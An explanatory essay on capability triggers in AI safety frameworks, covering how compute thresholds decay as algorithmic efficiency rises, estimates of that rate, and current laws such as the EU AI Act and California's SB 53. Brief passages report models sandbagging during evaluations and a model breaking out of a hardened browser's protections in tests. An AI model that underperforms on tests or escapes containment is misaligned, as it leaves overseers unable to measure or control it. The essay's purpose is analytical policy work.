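# Capability triggers in AI safety frameworks and how to keep them working as algorithms improve

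## What a capability trigger is and how it can weaken

A capability trigger is a measurement with a cut-off. Once an AI model reaches the cut-off, a company's safety policy or a law requires the developer to test the model, add safeguards or stop work on it. Since 2023, American rules for the most advanced models have set one such cut-off at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, first in a presidential order and later in California's law SB 53. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer operations than that.

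A model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so a unit of compute produces more capability than it used to. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute produces at a given time. Because it has risen, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold covers a different set of models than it did in 2023, even though the number hasn't changed. Trigger decay is a growing gap between the models a trigger covers and the models it was meant to cover, and it also affects triggers that use measures other than compute.

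### Safety frameworks and their if-then commitments

Many of these duties come from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model abilities or measurements require them to run tests, add safeguards, delay or stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

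The commitments share an "if-then" structure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains examples. A model reaches the level OpenAI labels High if it can give meaningful help to "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

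The ability named in the "if" is the capability threshold. A model that crosses it may still be acceptable to release if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. The Forum treats that judgment as a separate threshold for acceptable training or deployment. Writing both thresholds down early keeps a developer from having to decide what to do about a dangerous model in a hurry, with a product to ship. It also lets the developer put off safeguards against dangers that may be years away, rather than spending heavily to build them all at once.

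Anthropic's policy still starts from a table of capability thresholds, but the company has loosened what it commits to do when a model reaches one. Until February 2026, it committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment and turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It still promises to delay, as needed, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Williams and Freund first took a rather negative view of the change and later a more positive one, partly because the old commitment already had an escape clause.

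### Why a measurement stands in for the danger

Developers want to prevent harm on a very large scale. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can't wait for harm like that to happen before they react, and they have no record of past accidents from which to calculate its probability. So the frameworks base their triggers on what a model can do. One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking an area closely is that testers can build or adopt evaluations that measure the potential for harm in that area.

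An ability such as "can help a novice make a weapon" still can't be observed directly, so a second substitution is needed, with a measurement standing in for the ability. The trigger is this measurement and its cut-off. The measurement is often a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with a specific harm. Either substitution can fail on its own. A model may have the ability but cause no harm because other obstacles stand in the way, or it may have the ability but do badly on the test.

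OpenAI's Astra model is an example of this in practice. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, after Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. The duties began when OpenAI could not rule out the capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra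 had it.

### What triggers are for

Triggers do several jobs, and a measure that serves well for one may be hopeless for another.

- **Selecting models for scrutiny.** The trigger separates the few models worth examining from the many that are not.
- **Starting an evaluation.** The trigger fixes when testers must look again at a model or its successor. From 2024 Anthropic used a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, as the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records.
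- **Requiring safeguards.** OpenAI's High level does this before release.
- **Halting work.** OpenAI's Critical level does this during development.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so a run with twice the operations and twice the efficiency counts as four times as large. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that turn the raw model into a useful system.

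A measure used to select models for testing should be available early and easy to obtain. Training compute is both, since a developer has to plan and pay for the computation before the run begins. It is a crude measure, but selecting a harmless model only wastes some of the testers' time. Missing a dangerous model is more serious because nobody will then test it, so the threshold should be low, even though that means more testing.

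OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring took roughly 20% of the inference compute it covered (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). It also warns users that Astra's protections will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Developers need to avoid imposing these burdens on harmless models for no benefit, and also avoid releasing dangerous models without safeguards. The measure therefore has to be as close to the dangerous ability as testers can make it, even if that takes specialists and several weeks.

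A trigger for halting work is hard to design because it must be both precise and fast. It must be precise because a halt is the most burdensome duty, and fast because the work continues during testing. In handling Astra, OpenAI dealt with this by restricting part of the work when it could not rule out the capability, and leaving the question to be settled afterwards.

### Four types of threshold

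The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds sorts thresholds into four types, based on the terms in which developers state them. The closer a type is to the harm, the harder it generally is to measure.

Compute thresholds are the least direct measure of harm. They are simple to understand and check, and they have worked as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But a small model can have harmful abilities, and evaluators can be overwhelmed with work on large models that have none. The Forum concludes that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter".

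Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do. The Forum finds them the most common type because they are more directly linked to harm than compute is and testers can assess them today. Their weakness is that a threshold stated only in terms of ability leaves out context, such as who can use the system. The same ability may matter a great deal in a system open to everyone and very little in one that a dozen vetted specialists use.

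Risk thresholds set the acceptable level of expected harm, expressed as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage. In principle, this is what people want to know. Aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of failures and engineers who understand how aircraft break. AI developers have neither, and they would also have to get agreement on how many deaths are tolerable at what probability. A risk threshold based on guesses can look more exact than the capability threshold it replaces while containing less information.

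Outcome thresholds, which Meta's framework uses, start from a list of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that would lead to them. Testers then ask whether a model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The scenarios stay relevant longer than any particular test, and developers can keep useful abilities that do not complete a path to one of the outcomes. The weakness is the requirement that a model uniquely enable the scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that enables it, the next model adds little, and the one after that adds little to both. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep", in which many small steps add up to a large rise in danger without any of them crossing a threshold.

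Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Two of these depend on more than ability. The one on misaligned systems also depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what it has access to, and the one on research can be met by a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this version, but was still applying it to Astra in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September,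 describes a further framework as work in progress. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, which the Forum's June 2025 report classes as a capability threshold.

Capability thresholds do not solve the measurement problem. Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often and fixed ones might miss new risks or trigger too early. In its current policy, it concedes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The written rule names the capability, and staff choose the test and the passing mark when a model needs testing. It is hard for better algorithms to make such a rule obsolete, but it is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has followed it.

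### A simple model of decay

Let c be the ability that matters, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and let c\* be the level at which a rule is meant to impose a duty. Nobody observes c directly, so developers observe a measure m, such as training compute or a test score, and choose a cut-off T. The trigger fires when m reaches T, but it is meant to fire when c reaches c\*. These two points roughly coincide at first because developers choose T by looking at the models of the time. Decay is a later change in the relation between m and c.

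Suppose that a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach c\* when the rule takes effect, and that algorithmic efficiency then triples every year, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in a footnote to its policy. Reaching c\* would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A developer could then train nine models with the dangerous ability using the compute that one originally needed, and none of them would set off the trigger. The threshold would be the same in FLOP but nine times as high in effective compute.

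A trigger can fail in two ways. It misses a dangerous model when c is at or above c\* but m is below T, and it flags a harmless one when m is at or above T but c is below c\*. Lowering T reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a measure that tracks the ability more closely.

The level c\* can also move. Better vaccines or faster software repairs might make an ability less dangerous, and an unchanged threshold would then flag harmless models. It is more worrying when a threshold is defined by what a model adds to existing tools, because c\* then rises whenever someone releases a stronger tool. Some developers have therefore fixed the comparison to a date. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

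A trigger can weaken for several reasons, and they don't all cause the same kind of error. When a capability takes less compute to reach, the trigger mostly misses models that have it, as in the compute example. A related problem affects pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen (also called log-perplexity). Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so better post-training raises capability but leaves the loss unchanged.

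Tests can also suffer from benchmark saturation, which occurs when the leading models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes them. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks on known software flaws. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test demands, but not how much more it has. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data, and it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Both problems tend to cause false alarms if T is a fixed score, since models below c\* start to reach it too. Worse, they can lead testers to believe that a high score no longer means much.

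Gaming makes a trigger more likely to miss a dangerous capability. A developer that faces expensive safeguards has a reason not to find that a model needs them, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy. The incentive can matter even if no one cheats, because test results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out a model's full ability. A little less effort gives a lower score. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that lacked some basic elicitation techniques among the first year's shortcomings, though it judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low. The model itself may also hold back during tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Where OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging, its framework allows a conservative upper bound in place of the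 observed score.

Amendment can open the same gap as decay, although it isn't decay in the strict sense because the wording changes. Whoever sets a trigger can move T by a rule fixed in advance, which is called indexing, or by a new decision each time. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research by new decisions in February, April and July 2026, and acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such revisions may bring a trigger back into line with the danger, or they may loosen the trigger just as a model is about to reach it.

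## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Anyone who wants to correct a compute threshold for better algorithms needs to know how fast the algorithms improve. Suppose an ability first took C₀ operations of training. The compute it takes t years later is

C(t) = C₀ × g⁻ᵗ

where g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Anthropic's illustrative tripling is g = 3, which brings 10²⁶ FLOP down to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. At g = 6 the same ability would then take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at g = 60 only 2.8 × 10²². As halving times, these rates are about seven and a half months, a little over four and a half months, and two months.

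*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development later, gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of g. After two years, the compute needed differs by a factor of 400 between the two ends of that range. One A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). After the same two years, the ability would still take about 58,000 such chips running for a week at g = 3, and about 150 at g = 60.

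### Fitting a formula to old models

The canonical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting text in standard datasets. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss L to its number of adjustable parameters N and its amount of training data D:

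L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model's size N and its training data D grow. Ho and colleagues added the date to this equation by treating a year of progress as equivalent to multiplying N and D by fixed factors. They estimated these factors by fitting the equation to the 231 models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two factors together gives a single factor for compute.

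The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor g of about 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

That interval is probably too narrow. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets in the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review by one of the study's authors, puts the interval for g at 1.5 to 64 on updated data, with the central estimate still at 3. According to the review, the formula also assumes that every laboratory has the same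 algorithms at any given date, which is false and could bias g substantially in either direction. The original study excludes post-training by design, so it is a poor guide to the reasoning models that came after 2023.

### Comparing models of equal ability

Predicting encyclopedia text isn't an ability that anyone wants to put safeguards on. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability score S instead, which merges results from 38 benchmarks for 179 models. They assumed that within a family of models built to one recipe, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

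S = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute produces, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every model with known compute. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain in ability as one year's rise in b from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute, F, by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

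That calculation depends heavily on twelve models from one company. g is 4 if k comes from Llama 2 alone and 20 if it comes from Llama 3.1 alone. The statistical error within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 behaves differently. They trust it less, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

g can also be estimated without k. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) picked a level on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives g for that level. Repeating this at a series of levels for models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57, which the title rounds to 60. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The second came out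 7.5 months after the first, was more capable and took about a tenth of the compute, which is a pace of roughly fortyfold a year.

The levels disagree widely, however, with one giving a g of about 2 and another about 30,000. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix, got a median of 10 with a range from 2 to 400, and judged it unreliable. Scher replies that the method at least uses more models than the twelve Llamas. That's fair, but each line runs through only two to eight models. The method also selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so it picks up any model whose compute someone has underestimated. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which seems about the right width for this kind of data.

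Estimates from a single dataset can span most of the published range. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. They separated the gains that all developers shared from those particular to a company or a model. The shared gain was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of those parts. But the compute that major developers needed to pass a fixed, low score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or nearly sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or roughly fiftyfold a year.

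### Taking innovations out one at a time

Unlike a statistical fit, experiments can show which changes produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the design behind today's language models) with one modern component at a time replaced by its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements made a difference of less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

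Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If these trends continue up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contribute 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

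The factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a curve across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that modest changes in the slope could shift the exact multipliers. They also ran no experiments on data quality or post-training.

Still, if they are even roughly right, g depends on the compute scale and the baseline used to measure it. Suppose developers switch to mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model at a time, and train them with more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. So a rate measured in small experiments may be too low for a threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rate measured in the largest runs may be too high for small ones.

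### Why the figures run from 3 to 60

The estimates differ partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected pretraining innovations, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | All pretraining gains, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers on one benchmark | about 3.5-fold |
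| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher | The cheapest model at each level, with distilled ones | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted mean) |

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably explains a good part of the difference between the last two rows. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Estimates usually leave out the teacher's training compute, so the whole saving is counted as an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models where they could identify them. Scher kept them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is better for a trigger, because a distilled model with a dangerous ability is just as dangerous as its teacher.

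Post-training has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Most published compute figures cover only pretraining, so this improvement also appears to need no extra compute. Reasoning models use more compute while answering, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has shifted to the people running the model.

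Better data may matter more than better algorithms in the narrow sense. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared model designs and datasets from 2019 and 2025. They say a naive reading of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. The same amount of progress weakens a compute threshold equally whether it comes from data or algorithms. But developers can aim their data at benchmark tasks, and then g will be higher for a benchmark score than for the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

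The estimate also depends on the ability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy level with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. Those models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms. In Scher's data, raising the chosen score from 20 to 25 raises g from about 9 to about 210.

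Finally, many developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, and a few wrong guesses can make an estimate of g badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by outside estimates, used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a line through these two models gives a g of 5¹², or about 240 million. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a g of 200 because the database had incorrect figures for a couple of models.

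Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3 or 4 a year measure three different things, one of them the cost of running models rather than training them. Some recent work also relies on old numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the 8.4-month halving time from 2024 and a 2022 figure for image classification. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models improve about two to three times as fast as earlier models did. Those measures track ability, not compute efficiency, but the speedup makes it risky to assume that a g from before 2024 still holds.

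The best guess in the review for Epoch AI is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate covers all training, including post-training. For thresholds that apply to today's models, it seems a better starting point than a factor of 3, which describes pretraining in an earlier period.

### Repeating an old ability and reaching a new one

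All of this concerns the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has, which Scher calls catch-up. It does not cover how fast the best models improve at fixed compute. Distillation helps greatly with catch-up but much less at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better algorithms would raise their capability score by about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The best models actually improved by 0.55 a year, so algorithms account for a little over half of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues instead attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the top models at the start and end of their data. But their data stop in March 2025. Anthropic has since advanced the state of the art with some models trained using fewer than 10²⁶ operations,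 which is hard to explain if compute accounts for nearly all of performance.

If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, fixed compute could still limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so ability eventually levels off once compute stops growing.

Both rates affect a trigger tied to one dangerous ability. Until some model has the ability, the frontier rate determines how soon a developer can reach it with less compute than the threshold. After that, the catch-up rate applies, and it is probably faster because other developers have a model to learn from. The compute needed could therefore fall slowly for years and then drop sharply soon after the first model with the ability appears.

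Cheaper hardware adds to the fall in cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), drawing on work by Pilz and colleagues, estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At g = 3, the cost of training a model to a given ability then falls 3.9-fold a year. A group with a hundredth of the original developer's budget could afford the same ability after about 3.4 years at g = 3, 2.2 years at g = 6, and one year at g = 60. More people can therefore train a model with a given ability over time, which is called the access effect. Barnett warns that the necessary hardware could eventually become too small for governments to monitor.

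The same improvements also have a performance effect, giving every developer a more capable model for the same money. By the time the smaller group has caught up with the old model, the large developer usually has a better one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, large developers also get more out of each new algorithm. So the best-funded developers are likely to reach a new dangerous ability first, and many others will follow within a few years. Skilled developers can follow sooner, since Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

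### What an error in g does

Suppose a regulator lowers a threshold every year on the assumption that g is 3, when it is really 6. After three years, the threshold has fallen from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The ability now takes only 10²⁶/216, or about 4.6 × 10²³. The threshold is therefore eight times too high, and a developer could build a model with the ability without reaching it.

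If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold lowered at an assumed rate will be too high by a factor of (true g / assumed g)ᵗ after t years. With a true rate of 6 and an assumed rate of 3, the threshold is 2 times too high after one year, 4 times after two and 8 times after three. This is still much better than leaving the threshold unchanged, which would make it 216 times too high after three years. With the same assumed rate of 3, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years if the true rate were 10, and 8,000 times too high if it were 60.

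The opposite mistake, assuming 6 when the true value is 3, makes the threshold 8 times too low. This is the less serious mistake for a trigger that only selects models for testing, which is a reason to choose a value of g somewhat above the best guess. It is hard to say how far above, because with Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP could take anywhere from 8 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later.

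## Fixed compute thresholds and what they now miss

None of the compute thresholds in today's AI laws changes with g. Lawmakers set each threshold at a power of ten, and it stays there until someone amends it. People also disagree about which operations to count, which complicates working out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Counting the operations

Pretraining a dense model, which uses all its N parameters on every token, takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European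 Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used on a given token, so a very large model can still require only modest compute.

The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that there is no agreed standard for what else to count. Published compute figures usually leave out test runs and all post-training. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to leave out post-training too, because researchers had derived the scaling laws from pretraining compute alone and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of). Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring compute each time would be impractical.

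Those percentages date from 2024, before developers did reinforcement learning on a large scale. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour those that scored well. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, whether or not the developer trains on it, and training on it takes about 6 × N. If the developer trains on fewer than a third of the generated tokens, generating all of them takes more compute than the training does, so the compute total depends heavily on whether generation is counted.

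Lawmakers mostly chose a broad definition of training compute. A recital to the EU AI Act adds together the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, though its definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

### The thresholds and their duties

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
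|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological sequence data) | Notify the government of training, report on security, share the results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with further duties for large developers | In force |
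| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Enacted |

In Europe, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider can contest that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

California's law regulates developers based on the models they train. The National Law Review describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The most demanding duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For example, they must submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the official digest in LegiScan's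 *Bill Text*. A California Assembly bill analysis lists an amendment that excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, which left compute as the only way for a model to qualify.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the $5 million clause is more useful as an example of how to draft such a rule than as a guide to current New York law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* criticises the states' differing definitions, including cost tests of this kind. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built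 around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The argument over compute

Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from the scaling laws. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss tends to come with more ability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it goes wrong. People will also rely on it more widely, so its failures matter more. The weakest step in this argument is the one from loss to ability. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero at arithmetic until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. A compute figure can therefore be a reason to examine a model, but nobody can use it to deduce which abilities the model will have.

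The other premises behind compute thresholds are practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much a customer used without seeing its trade secrets. A threshold is hard to evade because, with a given architecture and algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

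Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to tell the regulator about a model and examine its risks, and that the results should then determine the safeguards. They allow some precautionary safeguards at the threshold itself, provided the developer can later remove any that prove unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, without a threshold to filter models, a regulator would have to demand dangerous-capability evaluations of every new one. That would mean thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and many startups couldn't afford them.

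Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against fixed compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises for policymakers. In her view, compute is a poor guide to ability because data quality, post-training and new architectures also matter. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Ability is also a poor guide to risk, because risk depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model as well. She also argued that a fixed number gives developers a reason to stay under it instead of making their models safer.

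Some of the evidence for this compares models by parameter count instead of training compute, which makes a real efficiency gain look much larger than it is. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the formula above gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama is about 22 times smaller but used about a fifth as much compute. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that Cohere also cites as inferior to a much smaller one.

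Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use compute to decide which models need reporting and testing. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, since a first filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds go out of date, where they rely on the change being gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

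### The Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, which is the best test of this dispute so far. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, added that many of them used considerably less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. These models therefore fall under the threshold even when Anthropic's reinforcement learning is counted.

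The disclosure most weakens the premise that a developer can't use less compute without getting a weaker model. That premise holds for a given architecture and algorithm, but Anthropic changed its methods and got frontier models with fewer operations than the 2023 threshold assumed. Heim and Koessler would call this progress rather than evasion, and they are right about the motive, but a regulator who relies on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still misses the model.

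It also weakens the assumption that outsiders can check the compute figure. McCandlish says that people have often overestimated the compute behind Claude, so a regulator working from public information would probably have been wrong too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could partly check these figures today, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover data centres that a developer owns.

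Fixed compute thresholds still have their cost and timing advantages. But Hooker's warning about the number itself has proved right within about three years of the executive order, and regulators did not adjust the number in that time.

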